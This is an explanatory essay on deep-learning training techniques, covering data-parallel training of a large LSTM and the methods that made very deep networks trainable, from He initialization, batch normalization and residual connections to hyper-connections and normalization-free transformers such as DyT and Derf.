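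Developers can also split one network across several chips, which then share the same texts and so need fewer texts in total. Newer methods can also train some recurrent networks in parallel over the sequence.

### A large recurrent network on 128 chips

The best test of the claim is a training run from the year after the transformer paper. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues at Nvidia (2018) trained a multiplicative LSTM, a variant of the LSTM, to predict the next character in 40 gigabytes of Amazon reviews. The model had a single layer of 4,096 units and about 90 million parameters. They used truncated segments of 256 characters and data parallelism, and did not split the network across chips.

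Each V100 chip processed 256 segments in parallel, so 128 chips processed 32,768 and handled 109 times as much text per second as one chip. Three passes through the data took 3.5 hours, whereas earlier researchers had needed a month for one pass with a network of the same size. Much of that improvement came from newer chips and 16-bit arithmetic, but the near-linear speedup from 1 to 128 chips shows that a recurrent network could use a fairly large cluster efficiently.

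It also kept each chip reasonably busy. The reported step times and network sizes imply about 35% utilization. A larger version with 8,192 units reached only about 21%, because it needed so much memory that just 96 segments fit on each chip. Vaswani and colleagues had described this problem, in which memory limits how many examples a chip can process at once. The larger network still reached a lower loss, so a bigger recurrent network remained worth training.

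The 3.5-hour run used about $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token (here, per character). That is more than three times the reported figure for GPT-1, OpenAI's transformer of the same year. So in 2018 a recurrent network could still use as much compute as a leading transformer, despite training serially.

The difficulty was in the size of the batch:

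| Chips | Segments per batch | Passes through the data | Hours | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,048 | 1.4 | 23.7 | 1.102 |
| 32 | 8,192 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 1.104 |
| 128 | 32,768 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.132 |

Training on 32 chips instead of 8 reached almost the same loss but took about twice as much data, so it was only 1.7 times faster. Training on 128 chips was 6.8 times faster than on 8, with slightly worse loss. When Puri and colleagues limited training to one pass through the data, the loss rose from 1.110 with the smallest of these batches to 1.218 with the largest.

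These results probably understate how well large batches can work. The usual rules for raising the step size along with the batch made training diverge at the two largest batch sizes, so the team used the same starting step size for every batch size. The step size fell to zero in the smaller-batch runs, but the large-batch runs ended before it did, and Puri and colleagues note that more training might have helped. The largest batch held only 8.4 million characters, or about 2 million tokens of ordinary length, well below the critical sizes later measured for transformers. Recurrent networks may have a lower critical batch size, or this network may have been poorly tuned.

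### How hard was the ceiling?

Dividing the critical batch size by the number of tokens each chip needs gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. The table shows this estimate for chips that need 300 operations per byte, assuming recurrent networks have the same critical batch size as transformers.

| Length of training run | Critical batch (tokens) | Chips filled by an LSTM, 1,024-token segments | Chips filled by an LSTM, 256-token segments | Chips filled by a transformer, 1,024-token texts |
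|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 billion tokens | 12 million | 39 | 156 | about 12,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 118 million | 380 | 1,500 | about 115,000 |

If each chip ran at 40% of a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second for 100 days, the 1,500 chips in the bottom row could perform about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and the transformer's 115,000 chips about $4 \times 10^{26}$. The smaller total is about 300,000 times the compute of GPT-1 but only about 1/200 of the nearly $10^{27}$ operations reported for GPT-6 Astra.

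Serial training therefore set a real limit for a developer who used data parallelism alone and loaded the weights from main memory at every step. Past that limit, extra chips would have saved almost no time. But the limit was far above the largest language models of 2018, and a developer could raise it by using shorter segments, keeping the weights on the chip, splitting the network across chips or accepting a later deadline. "Fundamental" is too strong a word for a limit that depends so much on engineering. The transformer's advantage was that it could keep roughly 75 to 300 times as many chips busy with the same batch, without any of these workarounds.

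## What made very deep networks trainable?

Another way to use more compute is to add layers, but in early 2015 the best image-recognition networks had only 16 to 30, and deeper ones were often worse. By December a team at Microsoft Research had trained a 152-layer network that outperformed them all. Most of the techniques behind this change carried over to transformers, and developers were still revising them for large language models in 2026.

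### Two obstacles to depth

The gradient for an early layer is the gradient at the output multiplied by one factor for each layer in between. If a typical layer contributes a factor of $\beta$, then $L$ layers contribute $\beta^L$. Over 100 layers, a factor of 0.9 makes the gradient tiny (it *vanishes*), and a factor of 1.1 makes it enormous (it *explodes*). In a real network each factor is a matrix, which can shrink the gradient in some directions and stretch it in others, but the effects compound in the same way.

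A deep network can also do badly when its gradients are neither too small nor too large. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained "plain" networks, which only stack layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Error rose with depth across networks of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers, and it was above 60% with 110 layers. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, an 18-layer plain network misclassified 27.94% of the test images and a 34-layer one misclassified 28.54%.

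The 34-layer network also had the higher error on the training images, so overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does poorly on new ones, wasn't the cause. A 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input on unchanged, but the optimizer failed to find a solution that good. He and colleagues called this the *degradation* problem.

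Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, because their plain networks used batch normalization (explained below) and they had checked that the gradients had a normal size. Training for three times as many steps didn't remove the problem either, so neither more layers nor a moderately longer run could fix the 34-layer network. They suspected that deep plain networks do keep improving, but exponentially slowly. If so, training long enough to overcome the problem would have taken far too much compute to be practical.

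### Starting with weights of the right size

A network starts with random weights, and their size determines how the signal grows or shrinks from layer to layer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived a rule for networks that use the *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose that a unit in layer $l$ multiplies each of its $n$ inputs $x_l$ by a weight $w_l$ and adds up the results to get $y_l$. If the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs and have a mean of zero, the variances add up:

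$$\text{Var}(y_l) = n\,\text{Var}(w_l)\,\mathbb{E}[x_l^2]$$

The inputs are the previous layer's sums after the ReLU. Those sums are as often negative as positive, so the ReLU removes half of their mean square, and $\mathbb{E}[x_l^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(y_{l-1})$. Substituting this gives

$$\text{Var}(y_l) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\text{Var}(w_l)\,\text{Var}(y_{l-1})$$

The signal keeps its size if $\tfrac{1}{2}n\,\text{Var}(w_l) = 1$, so the weights should have a variance of

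$$\text{Var}(w_l) = \frac{2}{n}$$

A unit with 512 inputs, for example, should start with weights whose standard deviation is 0.0625. The same equation applies to the gradient in the backward pass, because the ReLU blocks the gradient about half the time, but $n$ then counts outgoing connections.

An older rule, Xavier initialization, doesn't account for the ReLU and sets the variance of the weights to $1/n$. The variance of the signal then halves at every layer, so its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 128 over 14 layers, about 2,000 over 22 layers and about 33,000 over 30.

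Kaiming He and colleagues compared the two initialization rules at 14, 22 and 30 layers. With 14 layers the rules performed almost equally, giving ImageNet errors of 33.90% for Xavier and 33.82% for the new rule. With 22 layers both networks trained, but the one with the new rule started improving sooner. With 30 layers the Xavier network learned nothing, even when trained for longer, while the network with the new rule still trained. A test at 14 layers alone would have shown almost no gain from the rule that made the 30-layer network trainable.

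That network's error, however, was 38.56%, clearly worse than the 14-layer network's. Good initialization had let researchers train deeper networks, but the added depth had not improved accuracy.

### Batch normalization

The starting weights don't control what happens later, because every update changes them. *Batch normalization* therefore rescales the signal throughout training. For each unit, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, compute the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ of its summed input over all examples in the batch, and then replace that input $x$ with

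$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ (here a shift, unrelated to the factor above), so it can undo the rescaling wherever that lowers the loss.

If all the weights of a layer become $a$ times larger, the sums and their standard deviation both grow by a factor of $a$, so the normalized result stays the same. The gradient for those weights becomes $a$ times smaller. Large weights therefore get smaller updates, which limits their growth and makes larger step sizes safe.

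Ioffe and Szegedy tested this on a version of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, using ImageNet:

| Network | Initial step size | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalization and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with larger steps | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

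Batch normalization alone cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.3, an ordinary efficiency multiplier at this size. The better-known 14-fold reduction comes from the third row, where the researchers also removed or weakened several safeguards against overfitting, lowered the step size faster during training and shuffled the images more thoroughly. Both figures measure steps, and each step takes slightly more compute with normalization.

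Some of the other changes were possible only because of batch normalization. When Ioffe and Szegedy gave the original network the fivefold larger step size, its parameters grew too large for the computer to store. They also tried replacing the ReLU with the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function that passes back almost no gradient at either end, where it is nearly flat. This network reached 69.8% accuracy with batch normalization but never did better than guessing among the 1,000 classes without it. Batch normalization was therefore an enabling innovation for the sigmoid network, and its benefit cannot be measured as a ratio of training steps because the unnormalized version never reached a useful accuracy.

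### Residual connections

Batch normalization didn't cure degradation, since He and colleagues' plain networks already had it. Their remedy was to add each block's input to its output:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$$

The layers inside the block, $F$, only have to learn a correction to $x_l$. The block can pass its input on unchanged if training pushes these layers' weights toward zero, which should be easier than learning to copy the input through several nonlinear layers. The added path, or *shortcut*, has no parameters and requires almost no compute.

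He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what this does to the gradient. Applying the formula repeatedly from block $l$ to a later block $L$ gives $x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)$. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)\right)$$

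The 1 is the identity term, which carries the gradient from the later block straight back to the earlier one, whatever the weights in between. If each of 100 layers has a derivative of 0.01, a plain network multiplies the gradient by $10^{-200}$, while a residual network multiplies it by $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7. The gradient can still explode in a residual network. With derivatives of 0.1, the factor is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, so residual networks still need something to keep $F$ small.

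On ImageNet the shortcuts reversed the effect of depth:

| Layers | Multiply-adds per image | Plain network, error | Residual network, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |
| 50 | 3.8 billion | – | 22.85% |
| 101 | 7.6 billion | – | 21.75% |
| 152 | 11.3 billion | – | 21.43% |

With 18 layers, the plain and residual networks were equally accurate. The residual network's only advantage was learning faster at the start, so at this depth the shortcuts made compute only modestly more efficient. Going to 34 layers doubled the compute per image. The plain network got slightly worse, while the residual network's error fell by almost 3 percentage points. The three deepest networks used a different, more compute-efficient block, which accounts for part of their improvement, but the error kept falling from 50 layers to 152 as the compute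 tripled. These results are among the most direct evidence in the literature of an innovation making more compute usable.

On CIFAR-10, adding layers to the residual network helped only up to a point. Its error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110. A network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty and got nearly every training image right, but its test error was 7.93%. He and colleagues blamed overfitting. The network had 19.4 million parameters, probably too many for 50,000 training images, so the amount of data now limited useful depth rather than the architecture.

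Later experiments by He and colleagues confirmed that the shortcut has to pass the signal through unchanged. If every shortcut multiplies its input by $\lambda$, the identity term is multiplied by $\lambda$ once per block. Their 110-layer network had 54 blocks, so a $\lambda$ of 0.5 shrinks that term to about $6 \times 10^{-17}$ of its original size. The network failed to train properly with this scaling, whereas the original had an error of 6.61%. Putting a small learned layer on each shortcut raised the error to 12.22%, although that layer could have learned to copy its input and the same change had worked well in a 34-layer network. The team also moved normalization and the ReLU off the main path and into the blocks, which let them train a 1,001-layer network to an error of 4.62%.

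The gradient formula probably explains only part of the success of residual networks. The plain networks of 2015 had gradients of a healthy size but still degraded, so the shortcuts must do more than keep the gradient from vanishing. The blocks' outputs were generally small, which fits the idea that corrections are easier to learn, but these papers include no separate test of that idea.

Shortcuts of this kind were not entirely new. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had published a closely related design in May, seven months before the residual network. They borrowed the gates of the LSTM, using them between layers instead of between time steps:

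$$y = T(x)\,H(x) + (1 - T(x))\,x$$

Here $H$ is an ordinary layer and the gate $T$ outputs numbers between 0 and 1. Where $T$ is 0, the layer copies its input, so its derivative is 1. The researchers started training with the gates nearly closed so that, at first, the signal could pass through many layers.

*Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), the full version of the work on highway networks, compared plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on handwritten digits, trying 100 combinations of settings for both designs. Plain networks did well up to 20 layers but got worse beyond that. The 100-layer highway network did more than 100 times better than the plain network of the same depth, but only about as well as highway networks with 10 or 20 layers. The digits were probably too easy for extra depth to help.

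Highway networks therefore first showed that very deep networks could be trained, and residual networks showed that the extra depth could improve accuracy. When He and colleagues put highway-style gates into their 110-layer network, its error was 8.70% at best, and it failed with many initial gate settings. Although they were testing a rival design, they searched for the setting that suited it best.

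### Where a transformer normalizes

Batch normalization works poorly for text. The statistics depend on which other examples are in the batch, and a recurrent network needs separate statistics for every position, including positions that occur only in texts longer than any in training. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, computed the mean and standard deviation over the $H$ units of a layer instead, for one example at a time:

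$$\mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}(a_i - \mu)^2}$$

The layer then subtracts $\mu$ from each summed input $a_i$ and divides by $\sigma$. This works with a batch of one, and the calculation is the same during and after training. Ba and colleagues designed it mainly for recurrent networks, where the signal tends to grow or shrink at every time step, just as it does at every layer of a deep network. A year later, the transformer used both layer normalization and residual connections.

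The original transformer normalizes after adding the shortcut, an arrangement that researchers call *post-layer normalization*. Most later designs that keep a clean shortcut normalize only the input to each block, which is *pre-layer normalization*:

$$\text{Post: } x_{l+1} = \text{LN}\big(x_l + F(x_l)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Pre: } x_{l+1} = x_l + F\big(\text{LN}(x_l)\big)$$

Post-layer normalization rescales the shortcut at every layer. In 2016, Kaiming He and colleagues tested a similar design, with batch normalization after the addition, and the error of their 110-layer network rose from 6.61% to 8.17%.

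Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, analyzed how the choice affects the gradients at the start of training. Their argument rests on the fact that normalization divides by the size of its input, so the gradient passing back through it is smaller when that input is larger:

1. With post-layer normalization, every layer starts from a freshly rescaled vector. The vector that enters the last normalization has an expected squared length of about $\tfrac{3}{2}d$, where $d$ is the number of entries, however many layers came before. The bound on the last layer's gradient is therefore of order $d\sqrt{\ln d}$, without any dependence on depth.
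2. With pre-layer normalization, nothing rescales the shortcut, so each layer adds to the vector. After $l$ layers its squared length is between $(1 + \tfrac{l}{2})d$ and $(1 + \tfrac{3l}{2})d$. The final normalization, just before the prediction, then divides the gradient by about $\sqrt{L}$, and the bound is of order $d\sqrt{\ln d / L}$.

In transformers with 6 to 14 layers in both the encoder and the decoder, the measured gradient of the last layer stayed at about 1.6 as depth increased with post-layer normalization, but fell with pre-layer normalization. Post-layer normalization also made gradients smaller toward the input, so no single step size suited all layers, while gradients under pre-layer normalization were about the same size in every layer.

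One reason for warmup, the gradual rise in step size at the start of training, is that large gradients near the output combined with large early steps can ruin a network before it has learned anything. On a German–English translation task, a post-layer-norm transformer scored only 8.45 BLEU without warmup and about 34 with 4,000 warmup updates. With only 500, it scored 31.16 or 2.77, depending on the maximum step size. The pre-layer-norm transformer scored about 34 without warmup.

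At this depth, pre-layer normalization was an efficiency multiplier and a convenience, because warmup could substitute for it. The pre-layer network needed 9 passes through the data to match what the post-layer network achieved in 15, a factor of 1.7 fewer. For BERT, the pre-layer version needed 500,000 updates and the post-layer version needed 700,000. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its claim of a 40% speedup for the pre-layer version makes sense only in this order.) The pre-layer BERT used a step size three times as large, at which the post-layer one diverged.

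The theory describes only a simplified transformer before its first update, in which every token attends equally to all the others, so it doesn't explain why large runs sometimes diverge much later. It also doesn't prove that post-layer networks get harder to train with depth, since the bound for those networks doesn't depend on $L$. Xiong and colleagues support that claim with earlier experiments in which pre-layer transformers did better as the number of layers grew. A drawback of pre-layer normalization is that each new layer changes the vector proportionally less, because the vector keeps growing. By the formula above, the hundredth layer adds only about 1% to the vector's squared length at the start of training.

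### Wider residual paths

The residual connection kept its simple form for about a decade. *Hyper-connections*, a design from 2024, replace the single shortcut with several parallel streams, usually four. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams, writes its output back to them and also mixes them with each other:

$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l X_l + (H^{\text{post}}_l)^{\top} F\big(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l\big)$$

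The rows of $X_l$ are the streams, and the network learns all three $H$ matrices. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, found that hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027 in a preliminary test, 0.022 of which came from the mixing matrix $H^{\text{res}}$.

The mixing matrix also brought back the old problem, because the signal on the shortcut is multiplied by every layer's mixing matrix, just as it was multiplied by every $\lambda$ in the 2016 experiments. Nothing keeps the product of these matrices close to the identity. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found that it could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times. The loss jumped unexpectedly around step 12,000, and the gradients became unstable at the same time.

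Their remedy, *manifold-constrained hyper-connections* (mHC), requires each mixing matrix to be *doubly stochastic*, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and every row and column adds up to 1. With two streams, such a matrix might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

A doubly stochastic matrix has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) turns residual stream values of 10 and 2 into 9.2 and 2.8. The streams exchange information, but their total is still 12. A doubly stochastic matrix can't increase the overall length of a signal, and the product of two such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so repeated mixing can't increase the length at any depth. With one stream, the only such matrix is the number 1, which gives the ordinary residual connection.

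To get a doubly stochastic matrix, the network makes every entry positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is approximate, but it reduced the largest amplification from about 3,000 to 1.6. The final loss was 0.021 below that of the same model with ordinary residual connections, and the gradients were about as stable. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 63.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46.7% to 53.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

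Despite the jump in loss, the unconstrained version finished training and beat the ordinary model on all eight benchmarks. mHC beat the unconstrained version on seven of them, mostly by small margins. The experiment therefore shows a growing instability at 27 billion parameters, but it doesn't identify a size at which unconstrained hyper-connections stop working.

Compared with ordinary residual connections, mHC looks like an efficiency multiplier. Its advantage shrank slightly between 3 billion and 27 billion parameters. By Kaplan and colleagues' measured exponent, reducing a loss of about 2 by 0.021 is equivalent to using roughly 1.2 times the compute. Overhead offsets part of this gain. Four streams add few arithmetic operations, but without special software the shortcuts would require reading about ten times as many numbers from memory. After DeepSeek's engineers rewrote that software,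 training took 6.7% longer.

DeepSeek used mHC in its next generation of models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), by other researchers, argues that mHC's constraint restores stability but limits what the mixing matrices can express, and that approximation errors can build up over many layers.

*Motif 3* (2026) reports amplification in a different part of the design while training another large model. mHC allows the weights for writing a layer's output back to the streams to be as large as 2, and the paper found that these weights repeatedly enlarged the outputs until some values deep in the network became extreme. Its solution was to keep the limit at 2 at the start of training and then gradually lower it to 1.

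## Is any one of the depth techniques indispensable?

Researchers have trained deep networks without normalization, and in some cases without residual connections either, so neither technique is strictly indispensable. The successful substitutes also keep signals and gradients at a workable size from layer to layer, so this function seems to matter more than any one technique that performs it. However, the substitutes came years later, and most of them require more tuning or reduce accuracy.

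### Early substitutes

In a residual network without normalization, the signal grows with depth if the initial weights are ordinary. Each block's output has about the same variance as its input, so adding the two doubles the variance. Over the 54 blocks of a 110-layer network, the variance grows about $2 \times 10^{16}$-fold.

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, prevented this by choosing smaller starting weights. They noticed that when an update changes all $L$ blocks at once, the changes push the network's output in much the same direction and add up. Each block should therefore contribute only about $1/L$ of the total change. To achieve this in blocks of $m$ layers, they multiply the usual starting weights by

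$$L^{-1/(2m-2)}$$

which is about 0.14 for 54 blocks of two layers. They also set the last layer of each block to zero and add a few learnable numbers that shift and rescale the signal.

Fixup trained networks of up to 10,000 layers on CIFAR-10's small images, using the step size normally used for batch normalization. Its accuracy after one pass through the data matched batch normalization's, while two other initialization methods failed beyond 100 layers. One pass is enough to show that such a deep network can start learning, but not that the added depth improves it.

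Fixup did less well in full training runs. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network had an error of 27.6% with Fixup and 23.6% with batch normalization. The Fixup network had the lower error on its training images, so it was overfitting. Batch normalization adds noise because its statistics depend on which images share a batch, and this seems to limit overfitting. When Hongyi Zhang and colleagues added Mixup, which trains a network on blends of images, the error fell to 24.0% with Fixup and 23.3% with batch normalization. In English-to-German translation, where the transformer already had a strong safeguard against overfitting, Fixup matched layer normalization at 29.3 BLEU.

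Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, went further and removed both normalization and residual connections. They started each layer of a plain convolutional network with an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate a vector but doesn't change its length, so the signal keeps its size through thousands of layers. They also set the starting weights to zero everywhere except at the center of each filter, which kept neighboring parts of the image from blurring together.

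A 4,000-layer network with orthogonal weights reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits after about 7 passes through the data. The same network with ordinary random weights of equal variance was still below 60% after about 60 passes. With the full method, a 10,000-layer network reached 99% on the digits and 82% on CIFAR-10. The method relied on the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that is nearly a straight line around zero, instead of the more common ReLU.

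By 2021, networks without normalization could compete with the best image-recognition systems. In *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, Brock, De and colleagues (2021) listed the benefits of batch normalization in a residual network and replaced each one separately. They used fixed scaling factors to keep the blocks' outputs small and standardized weights to stop the average signal from drifting. Stronger regularization (safeguards against overfitting) made up for losing the noise that batch normalization adds during training.

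The remaining benefit was stability with large batches, which developers need in order to use many chips. An earlier network without normalization had matched batch normalization with 1,024 images per batch but did worse with 4,096 or more. Brock and colleagues fixed this by limiting the gradient $G$ of each unit relative to its weights $W$:

$$\text{if } \frac{\lVert G \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert} > \lambda, \text{ replace } G \text{ with } \lambda\,\frac{\lVert W \rVert}{\lVert G \rVert}\,G$$

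With $\lambda = 0.01$, a unit whose weights have a length of 2 can have a gradient no longer than 0.02. The value of $\lambda$ needs tuning, and larger batches require a smaller one.

Their largest network reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data. A smaller one matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading normalized network, and trained 8.7 times faster. Most of that speedup came from a design better suited to the chips, since the two networks need nearly the same number of operations per image. The same designs trained with batch normalization, which are a fairer comparison, were 20% to 40% slower and slightly less accurate.

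Two of the larger designs were unstable with batch normalization but trained well without it. Brock and colleagues suspected that the cause was the 16-bit arithmetic needed to fit these networks into memory, which may be too imprecise for computing batch statistics. Batch normalization had made deeper networks trainable in 2015, but by then it was an obstacle to enlarging some of them.

These substitutes appeared three to six years after batch normalization, and their designers worked partly from its observed effects. A developer who wanted a 100-layer network in 2015 had far fewer options. Without batch normalization, very deep networks would probably have arrived later, but the substitutes' success suggests that they would still have arrived.

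### Replacing normalization in transformers

The best-known recent substitute is Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Transformers without Normalization* (2025). They had plotted the outputs of trained layer-normalization layers against the inputs and found S-shaped curves in the deeper layers. Most values lay on the nearly straight middle part, while normalization squashed the few extreme ones. DyT imitates this curve directly:

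$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

The network learns $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. DyT treats every number separately because, unlike normalization, it doesn't compute a mean or variance for each token.

Zhu and colleagues tested DyT on four sizes of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, training each on 200 billion tokens. LLaMA normally uses RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalization that doesn't subtract the mean.

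| Model | Layers | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with DyT | Best starting $\alpha$ in attention | Best starting $\alpha$ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 13B | 40 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 34B | 48 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 70B | 80 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The largest run used about $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, so this evidence comes from a far larger scale than most comparisons of network designs. DyT required tuning, however, and Zhu and colleagues chose the starting values of $\alpha$ with trial runs of 30 billion tokens, each 15% as long as the full run. *Transformers without Normalization* reports in an appendix that LLaMA also needed an extra learnable scaling factor after its first layer, because training made poor progress without it. DyT also did poorly as a direct replacement for batch normalization in older image networks.

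DyT still does what normalization does. In an image transformer, $\alpha$ stayed close throughout training to the factor that normalization would have computed, the inverse of the signal's standard deviation. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh and kept only the scaling by $\alpha$, training diverged after reaching 61.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.5% for the complete DyT. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm and finds a related function that resembles normalization more closely than DyT does in how it treats extreme values.

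The exact curve matters less than its general shape. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested many functions in the same image transformer. A straight line cut off at −1 and 1 reached 82.3% accuracy, the same as layer normalization, while a straight line without cutoffs failed to train. Functions without an upper limit worked only if they grew slowly enough. The best function, Derf, is based on the error function from statistics and reached 82.8%.

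On GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Derf matched layer normalization at a loss of 2.94, while DyT reached 2.97. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, closing that gap would take DyT roughly 1.2 times the compute. In all ten models that Chen and colleagues examined, Derf and DyT had a higher loss on the training data than normalization did. The researchers attribute Derf's advantage on images to less overfitting. That benefit is probably smaller for language models that are trained on most of their text only once.

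Other researchers have raised objections. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) points out that researchers had tested DyT mostly with one amount of data, and a method that works by limiting overfitting could do much better or worse with a different amount. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, found a weakness in very deep networks.

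With a tanh-like function, as with pre-layer normalization, the variance of the signal on the residual path grows in proportion to depth. Layer normalization shrinks the squared gradient in proportion to that variance. A tanh-like function passes back a gradient only for values near zero, and the share of such values shrinks more slowly, as the square root of the variance. Block $l$ therefore multiplies the squared gradient by roughly

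$$1 + \frac{c}{l} \ \text{ with layer normalization,} \qquad 1 + \frac{c}{\sqrt{l}} \ \text{ with a tanh-like function}$$

where $c$ depends on the starting weights. If $c$ were 0.5 in both cases, 100 blocks would amplify the squared gradient about 11-fold with layer normalization and about 6,000-fold with the tanh-like function.

A smaller starting $\alpha$ reduces the amplification, but a deeper network needs a still smaller value, and too small a value slows training. In the LLaMA experiments, too, the larger and deeper models generally needed a smaller $\alpha$. In Alekseev's own tests, which were single, short runs on small images, transformers with Derf learned more slowly as they got deeper and failed beyond a certain depth, while those with layer normalization trained equally well at every depth without tuning. *Normalization-free transformers are subcritical*, a blog post on the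 same theory, reports that a 12-layer DyT transformer with a large starting $\alpha$ diverged without warmup. However, the 80-layer LLaMA trained well with DyT, so the problem seems manageable at depths that developers use.

The gain in speed has been small so far. In *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026) call DyT fragile in deep networks and propose a version that keeps its inputs within a safe range. Their version trains 1.6% faster than RMSNorm on average.

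Some supposedly normalization-free designs also keep some normalization. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) removes all learnable RMSNorm layers from a 330-million-parameter model, but adds simpler normalizations without learnable parameters in several places. The version with the most of these added normalizations had the lowest loss.

### Removing normalization after training

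If a trained network can do without normalization, normalization matters mainly for training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on the four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation that layer normalization computes for each token with a fixed average, which makes the layer a linear operation.

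Replacing all of these layers at once damaged the model beyond repair, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each change to let the loss recover. They also added a penalty for signals whose size varied between tokens. The process took 300 to 800 training steps, depending on the model.

Without normalization, the largest model, GPT-2 XL, ended with a loss of 2.505, compared with 2.480 for a copy that received the same extra training but kept its normalization. Longer training didn't close this gap. On The Pile, a large collection of text, a few unusual sequences raised the modified model's average loss to 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. On a version of The Pile filtered to remove tokens that were absent from the retraining data, the gap was again only 0.025. Normalization apparently still protected the model against inputs unlike its training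 data.

These results suggest that layer normalization is needed more to train a network than to compute the function it has learned. They don't show that training could have succeeded without normalization, because normalization had already shaped the weights, and the penalty trained the network to control the size of its signals itself.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gradually removes normalization during pretraining. The loss stayed very close to an ordinary transformer's as long as the final normalization, just before the prediction, remained. Without it, the scores that the model converts into probabilities grew rapidly unless an extra penalty limited them.

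### Do networks use the added depth?

A network can be trainable at great depth without becoming more accurate. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on new images stopped improving beyond some tens or hundreds of layers. With a simpler version of their initialization, accuracy fell with depth, to about 70% at 2,048 layers, although the network classified every training image correctly. Their 10,000-layer network reached 82% on CIFAR-10, while a 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9%.

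The 110-layer residual network of He and colleagues had reached about 93.5% accuracy on the same images. The comparison favors the residual network, because the plain networks used tanh and none of the usual training refinements. Still, Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably improve what a network can learn and also make it easier to train. If so, an initialization method that keeps signals at the right size replaces only part of what those techniques do.

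*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that many late layers in these models contribute little, and traces the problem to the growth of the residual signal under pre-layer normalization. By Alekseev's analysis, the signal also grows when a tanh-like function replaces normalization, so that change alone would probably not make late layers more useful. Adding such layers uses more compute on every token but may reduce loss very little.

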